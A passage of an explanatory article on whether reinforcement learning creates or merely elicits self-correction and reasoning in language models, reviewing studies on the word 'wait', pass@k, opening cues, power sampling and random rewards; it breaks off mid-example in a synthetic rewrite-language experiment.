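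Eighteen of the models came from zero-RL on base models whose output lacked the word "wait". Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote it. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. The base model does badly under this run's prompt template, which exaggerates the accuracy gain but doesn't affect the word count for "wait". The models hadn't switched to "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check" either.

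Olmo 3 gives a better view of when the word enters, because its developers released versions from every stage. These are the figures for the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After zero-RL on maths (average of six rounds of sampling) | 12.68 | 84.9% |

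During mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces, the model went from writing "wait" once every 25,000 tokens to once every 250. Annotators also judged more of these uses to be reflective, 15 of 27 after mid-training compared with 2 of 27 from pretraining. The traces are the obvious explanation, but mid-training also changed the mixture of maths, code and question answering. To be sure, researchers would have to repeat mid-training without the traces.

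Fine-tuning on reasoning traces has a similar effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from bases that did not write "wait", 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per thousand tokens, and the median across all 14 was 3.54. The other model, from NVIDIA, rarely wrote "wait" but began many sentences with "but" and "perhaps", apparently because it had learned different phrases from its training examples.

One zero-RL model, General-Reasoner, did learn to write "wait." Trained from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, it used the word 0.29 times per thousand tokens, mostly in what look like real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues found the word once in 434,190 tokens from the base model, so the rate rose more than a hundredfold. They suspect the habit was already latent in the base model, because Alibaba raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in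 Qwen3's pretraining, though it is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces. The training method also seems to matter. When they trained the same base with their own version of GRPO, the rate briefly reached 0.08 and then fell to 0.03.

This exception is less surprising given that a run that samples many millions of tokens will include some very rare phrases, which rewards can then strengthen. The late spike of "wait" in R1-Zero could be a similar case, but R1-Zero is more than twenty times the size of the largest model in the reinforcement learning runs that Kou and colleagues examined. Their study makes it unlikely that rewards routinely produce the word, but it doesn't settle what happened in R1-Zero, the most famous run.

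Newer models will make this harder to investigate. All four Qwen3.5 base models in the study already write "wait" roughly once or twice per thousand tokens, so zero-RL on them can't show whether rewards would have produced it.

### What rewards do to an inherited word

In Olmo 3's zero-RL run, the rate of "wait" rose to 17.0 per thousand tokens, then fell to about 12. The share of occurrences in the standard form, "Wait" followed by a comma, dropped from 89 per cent at the start to 38 per cent by the end. Chains such as "Wait, wait" became almost twice as common relative to all uses of the word, and the sentences it opened shrank from about twelve words to six. On one problem, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the final model wrote it 36 times in a slightly longer solution. The base model used it in the question "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is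 2/1."

The reward credits every token in a successful answer equally, so training reinforces pointless uses of "wait" as well as those that introduce a useful recheck. With a lower temperature, the trained model overused the word, writing it about once every 13 tokens, and 29 per cent of its answers reached the length limit.

But training with rewards doesn't always make the word more common. Kou and colleagues trained the same Olmo 3 base model with their own version of GRPO, without a penalty for drifting from the original model. After 400 steps, the word's rate was 0.81 times the base model's, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the Olmo developers' run. When the Olmo developers applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, the rate hardly changed.

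In the most informative experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a model to write "wait" and expected rewards to make the word more frequent, but it disappeared. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. They then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps. Accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent, and the word did not appear in a sample of more than three million tokens.

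The length limit was one possible reason "wait" almost vanished. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers hit the limit and received no reward, which favoured shorter answers with fewer asides. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with the limit raised from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens, the same thing happened. They also trained a version whose planted sentences began with "Next," instead of "Wait". It reached 66.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.2 per cent for the "Wait" version. The planted "wait" was only a way to begin a sentence, so it probably didn't help the model get answers right.

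### Base models that recheck their work

These counts concern vocabulary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models already reflect on their work. It gave 500 MATH questions, in R1-Zero's template, to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it suggested checking for an error and going back to the conditions of the problem.

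To count such cases, Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again", and separately asked GPT-4o-mini whether each answer was reflective. They left out "wait" because it gave too many false positives. The phrases they kept could also give false positives. For example, one model wrote "increase k and check again" while searching through values of k, not while rechecking earlier work. The team therefore combined the two methods, and found self-reflection in nearly all the base models, including those from the Qwen2.5 family.

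The count was generous, since a question qualified if just one of eight answers was reflective. It shows that base models sometimes reflect, but not that they do so often. Occasional reflection is still enough for GRPO to reinforce.

A model can reflect without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in Qwen2.5, but Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models favoured "double-check" and "check again", while Llama models from Meta often wrote "think again". They suspect that the differences come from the pretraining data.

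### Planting errors during pretraining

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI (2025) looked at an earlier stage of training. They tested 40 versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, saved at different points in its training. They took correct worked solutions, had another model insert small mistakes that led to a wrong answer, and added "Wait," at the end. OLMo 2 then had to continue from there. The questions covered maths, code, logic and general knowledge.

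A version with 7 billion parameters, trained on only 198 billion tokens, continued one such solution with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." The model recovered from at least one planted mistake in 231 of the 240 combinations of six question sets and 40 versions of the model, but a single success among hundreds or thousands of questions was enough to count. It is better evidence that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of computation. The share of answers in which the model explicitly pointed out a mistake also rose with computation.

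The models had more trouble with their own errors. The researchers chose questions that every saved version of a given size had answered wrongly, then showed each version its own faulty reasoning followed by "Wait,". In 154 of the 240 combinations, the model corrected itself at least once. More pretraining made models considerably better at pointing out their errors, but on most of the tests it was less strongly linked to correcting them. On one set of coding questions, the models began to point out their mistakes well before they could fix them.

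This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. Every answer in the test of OLMo 2's own errors was initially wrong, so revision couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also let models revise right answers, and much of the damage came from those revisions.

Shah and colleagues also tested what "Wait," contributed. On school maths problems with planted errors, they compared it with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". The results closely followed

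accuracy with "Wait," = e · B + (1 − e) · A

Here e is the share of answers in which the model explicitly acknowledges an error, B is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and A is how often, with no added text, it gets the right answer without mentioning an error. If e is 40 per cent, B is 50 per cent and A is 10 per cent, the accuracy with "Wait," would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. Once a model had acknowledged an error, it did about as well as if someone had told it about one, so much of the difficulty lay in noticing the error.

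The researchers count any correct answer after a planted error as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error. This is too broad, because the model might have ignored the faulty solution and solved the problem from scratch. Their results for explicit reflection avoid this problem. The researchers used another language model to detect explicit reflection, and checked its decisions against human labels on three sets of questions. At least 95 per cent of the cases it identified as reflection were correct, but it missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the actual cases.

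Without prompting, the OLMo 2 base model with 7 billion parameters writes "wait" only 0.16 times per thousand tokens, according to a count by Kou and colleagues. The experiment therefore supplied a cue that the model rarely produces on its own. By the end of pretraining, the model had some ability to respond to errors but little tendency to look for them.

### Priming a model before the rewards begin

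If reinforcement learning builds on behaviours a model already has, adding the right ones beforehand should help. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four behaviours: checking results, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and backward chaining, which means working from the desired result towards the starting point. A model's tendency to do these things before reinforcement learning strongly influenced how much it improved.

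The researchers also used a small amount of fine-tuning to teach the behaviours to models that lacked them, and these models then improved significantly too. Because the researchers changed the behaviours directly, this is stronger evidence that the behaviours cause improvement than a comparison between models that happen to differ. They warn that their list of behaviours isn't complete, and that rewards probably strengthen or suppress different behaviours in different tasks.

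This is compatible with Kou and colleagues' finding that training with rewards erased a planted "wait", which was only a way to open sentences. Gandhi and colleagues planted ways of working, and rewards for correct answers tend to preserve a check that catches mistakes but not a decorative word. Priming is also a designed step. When people choose the behaviours and put them into the model before training it with rewards, the later improvement can't show that rewards alone would have produced those behaviours.

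### Does "wait" signal a mistake?

A model that self-corrects usefully should revise after mistakes but not after correct steps. To test this, Kou and colleagues prepared the opening steps of a correct solution to each problem and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within the next two sentences. They counted a marker after an error as a hit and one after correct steps as a false alarm.

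A model could score many hits simply by writing "wait" all the time, so the researchers used two measures from the psychology of perception:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the marker distinguishes errors from correct steps better. A lower c means that the model uses it more readily in both cases. For "wait" in Olmo 3, the results were:

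| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The trained model responded to far more errors, with a few more false alarms, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common. This is the study's best evidence that rewards improved something, even though the model often used the word idly. The evidence comes from a single training run and covers only arithmetic errors. The test also records only whether the model raises a doubt, not whether it then fixes the mistake.

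If errors are rare, even a fairly sensitive alarm can be wrong most of the time. Suppose one step in twenty contains an error. At the trained model's rates, about 13 per cent of its "waits" would follow a step with an error, and the rest would be false alarms. The figure for the base model would be 11 per cent.

### Most reflections confirm the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what reasoning models do after they reach an answer. Across eight models and several sets of maths problems, they located every candidate answer in each trace and compared the accuracy of the first with that of the last. The later reflections mostly confirmed the first answer, and the model's final accuracy depended mainly on whether its first try was right.

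The models also reflected less on harder problems, where ideally they would check more. On MATH-500, they reached a first answer early and then went over it repeatedly. On the much harder AIME problems, they reached a first answer later and reflected on it fewer times. Kang and colleagues conclude that the amount of reflection doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

The comparison begins only once the model has stated an answer, so these results don't show that all self-correction is useless. DeepSeek-R1, for example, corrected its slip over x³ = 1 before it had an answer. The injected-error test is about this kind of correction during the work. A model could catch errors as it works and still waste thousands of tokens rechecking a finished solution.

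Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection helps R1-Zero itself. They took questions that had prompted at least one reflective answer, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, since a model might be more likely to reconsider when its attempt is already going badly. The researchers also point out that reflection could have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, even if it no longer helps the finished model.

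Some of this research uses language models to judge what counts as reflection, and their judgments can be badly wrong. Kou and colleagues had annotators label 60 sentences from Olmo 3 before and late in its zero-RL run. By the human labels, weighted to represent all sentences, the share that revised something rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent. One model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, while another's showed a rise. The researchers also tested the effect of inserting "Wait," after correct steps, but the result was inconclusive because the main judge's labels matched human labels too poorly.

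### When to use an old habit

Even if self-correction comes from earlier training, as the evidence suggests, rewards may teach a model when to use it and how to use it well. The habit helps little if the model rarely uses it or uses it at the wrong moment. People who say that self-correction emerged in R1-Zero could mean that the model learned when and how to use it from rewards.

Olmo 3's zero-RL run supports the reply. The base model already wrote "wait" but missed more than half of the injected errors. After training, it missed about a quarter. The human labels also suggest that real revisions became more common, although the sample was small. Early versions of OLMo 2 could often recover from an error once they had acknowledged it, which shows how much room there was for such an improvement.

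However, the improvement depends on how developers train the model. In the thinking versions of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning and hardly changed how well revision markers distinguished errors from correct steps. The d′ for all revision markers went from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The timing that Kang and colleagues measured is also far from ideal. If reasoning models do learn from rewards when to reflect, they learn it imperfectly, perhaps because training usually doesn't penalize a needless recheck of a correct answer.

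The reply also changes the claim from "rewards taught the model to correct itself" to "rewards taught the model to notice more of its errors." DeepSeek-V3-Base already corrected itself occasionally, so the behaviour was not new, and the revised claim is about skill instead. It fits Olmo 3 well, but nobody has yet tested it on R1-Zero by giving the model the same solutions with injected errors before and after training.

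## How much of the gain was already in the base model?

DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes corrected itself before DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn it into R1-Zero, and other parts of R1-Zero's ability may also have come from the base model. If reinforcement learning mostly elicits reasoning, meaning that it gets a model to use an ability it already has, the base model should be able to produce similar results without it. Researchers have tried to get such results by giving base models more attempts, supplying the first words of their responses and changing how the software picks tokens.

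### Giving the base model more attempts

A metric called pass@k gives the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts has a 73 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 256.

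This can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 2 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning might then raise the rate to 60 per cent on one problem and lower it to zero on the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

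With one attempt, the trained model is fifteen times better. With 256, it solves half as many problems as the base model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions that had gone through zero-RL on maths problems. The RL models did better with a single attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL version at k = 128. The trend also held in programming and in maths problems with images.

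During one RL training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved nearly every problem that the RL model solved. On two AIME problems, the RL model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the answers the base model was most likely to write.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model produce good solutions more often but adds no new ones, and loses some that the base model could find. With distillation, by contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored clearly higher than its base model across the whole pass@k curve.

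### Lucky guesses and large budgets

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@k therefore doesn't have to reflect any reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the problems that the models rarely got right. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23. On the AIME, the base model had done so for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

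In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) think guessing matters much more. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. Another language model graded the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand. By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

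They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's attempts reason soundly, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty reasoning 10 per cent. The average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.439. Under GRPO, which compares each answer with the rest of its group, the average advantages are

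sound reasoning: (0.90 − 0.26) / 0.439 = +1.46

faulty reasoning: (0.10 − 0.26) / 0.439 = −0.36

Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though some lucky guesses also get rewarded.

The two groups disagree about how often base models reason soundly on hard problems. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand, which is more reliable than using a language model as the judge, but they did so for only a few dozen problems. The language-model judge covered far more solutions, but it also required the reasoning to be complete, so it may have rejected valid solutions that were terse.

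Another objection to pass@k is that nobody uses a model this way. Someone with a hard maths question usually has no answer key and can't tell which of 256 answers is right. For that person, a rise in first-attempt accuracy from 2 to 60 per cent is a large improvement. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its usefulness. They concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic. Those numbers of attempts seem relevant to training, since GRPO can reinforce even occasional successes.

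The results also apply only to the training methods that Yue and colleagues tested. They don't establish whether a model trained for much longer could surpass its base model, and other researchers have built controlled tasks on which models trained with reinforcement learning do.

### Two tokens that start the reasoning

Giving a base model more attempts at a problem can show that it sometimes succeeds, but doesn't explain why it usually fails. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that success depends a lot on how the model's answer begins. Half of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's correct answers to MATH-500 problems started with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14 per cent of its incorrect answers.

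To test whether such openings cause better reasoning, they chose one for the model and let it write the rest. They listed the 20 two-token openings the model was most likely to produce, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems for each opening, and picked the opening whose answers agreed with one another most. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The best-performing opening for Olmo 3 was a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay". Adding these two tokens raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 per cent without changing its parameters, compared with 75 per cent for the developers' zero-RL version. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent. The exact scores depend on the test settings, since Kou and colleagues measured 51 per cent for the same Olmo base model, but the gain is too large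 to be explained by differences in settings.

The opening changed how the model answered. Phrases such as "let me double-check" occurred in 97 per cent of answers that began with the "Okay" cue, but in only 5 per cent of those that began with "To". The average answer also grew from 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings produced answers twice as long that were less accurate than those with no cue.

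Timing also mattered. In a separate test, accuracy was 38 per cent without "Okay". Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy to between 69 and 71 per cent, but inserting it at the start of the third or a later paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 per cent.

Wang and colleagues trained the two base models with GRPO, which raised the probability of the Olmo opening cue from 14 to 65 per cent and that of the Qwen cue from 4 to 58 per cent. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed most in the first two tokens and were mostly the same after that when both models continued the same text. Adding the cue to the untrained Olmo model helped about as much as 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

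### Making "chicken" a cue for reasoning

"Okay" contains no mathematical advice, so its effect must come from something the model has learned. The word opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate it with the kind of text that follows.

In one experiment, researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of the mid-training data and trained the model again. With the original data, starting an answer with "Chicken" ruined it. On one factorisation problem, the model invented a question about chicken nuggets instead. After the edit, the model solved the problem and checked its work when given the same opening. Accuracy on MATH-500 with the "Chicken" opening rose from 2.4 to 37.2 per cent, about the same as with "Okay".

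In a similar edit, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, and the prompt "Think duck duck goose" became about as effective as "Think step by step".

These experiments are stronger evidence than the 83 per cent figure because the researchers changed the data but kept the same starting model, data order and random seed. They show that people can set, deliberately or by accident, which word starts a model reasoning. They don't show that mid-training created all of the reasoning, because the "Okay" opening still worked in the model trained on "chicken" and had already improved accuracy before mid-training.

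### Borrowing 4 per cent of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used harder problems to test whether the opening accounted for the whole gain, in which case the rest of the RL model's choices would hardly matter. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model got 10.0 per cent right on a single attempt, and the RL model got 19.3 per cent.

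They then combined the two models while writing each answer:

1. Both models process the text so far, and the software finds the most likely next token for each.
2. If the two tokens differ, the software adds the RL model's token.
3. If they are the same, the software samples a token from the base model in the usual way.

The software used the RL model's token at about 4 per cent of positions, or roughly 250 times in an average answer. Accuracy rose to 18.4 per cent, which recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. The answers also became nearly as long as the RL model's, and about twice as long as the base model's own, because each token from the RL model affects everything the base model writes after it.

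All the combined answers began with "Alright". To measure how much this word contributed, Zhang and colleagues gave the base model the opening and no further help:

| Method | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| The RL model's token wherever the two models differ | 18.4% |
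| RL model | 19.3% |

The opening recovered 35 per cent of the gain, and the RL model's later tokens added more than that. Choosing the base model's most likely token at the same positions helped much less, so most of the later benefit came from the RL model's specific tokens.

Few of these tokens look like familiar signs of reasoning. The researchers examined successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three-quarters of the changes replaced one ordinary word with another, while opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2 per cent. Some of the pause words came at useful moments, though. In one answer, the borrowed "Wait" came just after a total and led into a check for double-counting.

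Fixed rules for inserting "Wait" didn't reproduce this. One rule inserted it whenever the base model started a new heading after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Another inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the RL model writes "Wait" between five and six times per answer. A badly placed "Wait" can interrupt reasoning that was going well. These results cover only the rules tested, and a learned rule might do better.

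The software had to run the RL model at every step to find out where the two models disagreed and what to write instead. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the base model was 96 per cent of the way to matching the RL model.

The combined method also complicates the argument from pass@k:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
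| Combined | 19.0% | 67.5% |

As Yue and colleagues would predict, the RL model had lost its lead over the base model by the 256th attempt. Yet its token choices helped the combined method solve more problems than the RL model did alone. The RL model's pass@256 therefore understates how useful its choices are, perhaps because its answers have become too similar. Zhang and colleagues caution that this result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created new solutions. The combined method's lead over the base model was also slightly too small to rule out chance.

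### Why the opening matters more in one study

The same measure of recovery gives very different results for the opening in the two studies. In Wang and colleagues' test of Olmo 3 on MATH-500, it recovered 109 per cent of the gain, (78 − 42) / (75 − 42), compared with 35 per cent for Zhang and colleagues. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
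|---|---|---|
| Base models | Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) |
| Main benchmark | MATH-500 | AIME 2022 to 2025 |
| Length limit | 31,744 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

The benchmark probably explains some of the difference. On an easier problem, a model may only need to write out its steps, whereas a long AIME solution gives it more chances to make a bad choice later on. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' cue also brought Qwen3 to the level of its RL version on the 2024 AIME.

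The length limit may matter because the opening makes the base model reason for longer, so it may reach a limit of 8,192 tokens before it answers. The choice of model probably matters too. Olmo 3 had seen many reasoning traces that began the same way, so its opening may be an unusually strong cue. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 among those they tried.

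The RL models were also trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues used a set of about 17,000 maths problems, while Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen model on the MATH training set. Harder or longer training might change more of a model's later choices. Researchers would have to change one factor at a time to separate these explanations.

### Choosing more probable answers

If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likely answers even likelier, software could do the same thing without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. It picks a whole answer y with a probability proportional to

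p(y)^α

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the answer and α is 4. If one answer is twice as probable as another, power sampling picks it 16 times as often.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely tokens, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose opening A leads to a single answer with a probability of 40 per cent, while opening B leads to three answers with a probability of 20 per cent each. B is the more likely opening, at 60 per cent in total, so sampling at a low temperature with the same exponent picks A 16 per cent of the time. Power sampling compares complete answers, so it picks A 84 per cent of the time.

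No software can compare every possible answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation. Their algorithm generates a block of text, goes back to a random position and rewrites everything after it, usually keeping whichever version is more probable under the base model. It attempts ten such rewrites per block. On MATH-500, this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a method that is designed to sample answers with the same probabilities and runs 7 to 40 times faster.

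These were the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO, trained on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in maths and beat it in programming, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. It also kept the variety that RL models lose, so it did better than GRPO when both were given many attempts. However, lowering the temperature alone provided more than three-quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH-500.

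Karan and Du did not test the method on the AIME. Zhang and colleagues did, and found no consistent improvement. With the method, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 per cent on the 2024 exam, compared with 10.0 per cent with standard sampling, and 13.8 per cent on the 2025 exam, about the same as when it always took the most likely token. Their 8-billion-parameter model did worse with the method than with standard sampling on both exams. The method also made the smaller model repeat itself more often, and the share of answers that never reached a result rose from 12 to 22 per cent.

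This may be because the most probable text is not always the best reasoning. A familiar but wrong approach can be more probable than an unusual one that works, and a model can assign a high probability to repeating itself. The result also depends on the 8,192-token limit, but it is still good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that reinforcement learning only favours answers that were already likely.

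### Rewards that ignore the answer

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so if training with it improves a model's accuracy, the improvement must come from somewhere else. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1.

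The ICML conference version of the paper attributes this to GRPO's clip function, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 2 per cent can rise only to 2.4 per cent in one update. A token with a probability of 90 per cent cannot reach its limit of 108 per cent. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and *Spurious Rewards* argues that this strengthens the model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. This Qwen model has a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

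Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. It lists clipping as one of three competing explanations for the gains.

A second explanation is that the Qwen model had memorised parts of the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation is that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

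*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the Qwen gains but found that the prompt format didn't suit the base model, so its starting score was probably too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including this one. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the required format. Karan and Du's low-temperature result is consistent with this, since they improved the same model by 19.4 points on the same benchmark without any training.

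*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random rewards as a test of what a model can already do. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with the instruction "Solve the math problem". The rewards were uninformative in both cases, so the difference came from how the model responded to the instruction.

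The results of training with random rewards are therefore good evidence that a large benchmark gain can come from behaviour the base model already had. We can't conclude much from them about reinforcement learning in general, because the most dramatic results come from one family of models on a benchmark those models may have memorised.

### What elicitation implies

If reinforcement learning mostly elicits an ability, the base model must already have it. A network with random parameters could not solve maths problems, whatever opening word it was given. The base model learned to solve them by predicting text, because working out the next step of a solution helps to predict the next words. Optimisation did produce the reasoning, but much of the pressure came from the prediction loss rather than from a reward for right answers.

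Some of the gain also came from text people selected for the purpose, such as the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. The "chicken" experiment shows that such data can determine what triggers the reasoning. Distillation, which widened the range of problems a model could solve in Yue and colleagues' tests, also relies on traces that people choose. It is misleading to say that reasoning arose in models trained on such traces just because training rewarded right answers.

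Elicitation still matters to users, because a model that can solve a problem is less useful than one that usually does. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that reinforcement learning does more than get the model to start reasoning, since more than half of the gain came from choices after the opening. Those choices may draw on knowledge the base model already had, but selecting the right one at the right moment is also a skill.

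Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths and programming. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, used psychological tasks to look for limits in other areas. They had Qwen3 models work through each task with a series of specialised prompts, and compared this with the same models' built-in thinking mode. With the prompts, the larger models matched or beat their thinking mode at arithmetic, programming and estimating probabilities, but fell short in tasks involving risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty. Even with thinking mode off, these models had already been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the successes can't show what a base model could do. The failures suggest that the thinking mode provides something that prompting doesn't easily replace.

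## Can reinforcement learning build a procedure the model did not have?

Maths benchmarks can't settle this question, because a method that looks new may already be in the model's training text, which is too large to search for every version of an idea. With an invented task, researchers can write all the relevant training data themselves. They then know which steps the model has seen and can check every step it writes afterwards.

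### A language with known rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a language with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three fixed expansions, which are strings of two to six letters, and each string can contract back into its letter. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of these rewrites, which applied one rule at each step and had no goal.

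During reinforcement learning, the model received a long word and a target letter, and had to contract the word to that letter, writing out each step. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and ended with the target letter, and 0 otherwise. The format check required each line to begin with the word that ended the previous line, but it didn't test whether the rewrites obeyed the rules.

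Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. Every line contains the whole word before and after the rewrite, so a long word uses up the limit quickly. The researchers sorted the problems into five groups. A model that applied one rule at a time could fit its answers within the limit only on the easiest group, even if it made no mistakes.

The model could get around this by merging rules. Suppose that "ae" contracts to "c", and "bc" contracts to "a". Reducing "bae" one rule at a time takes two steps:

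1. bae → bc
2. bc → a

A merged rule turns "bae" into "a" in one step. It is valid because two legal steps give the same result, but the pretraining data never contained the one-step version.

A longer example from the study reduces "bbimrgdg" to "b":

1. bbimrgdg → bbqgdg ("imr" becomes "q")
2. bbqgdg → bbqjg ("gd" becomes "j")
3. bbqjg → sqjg ("bb" becomes "s")
4. sqjg → b
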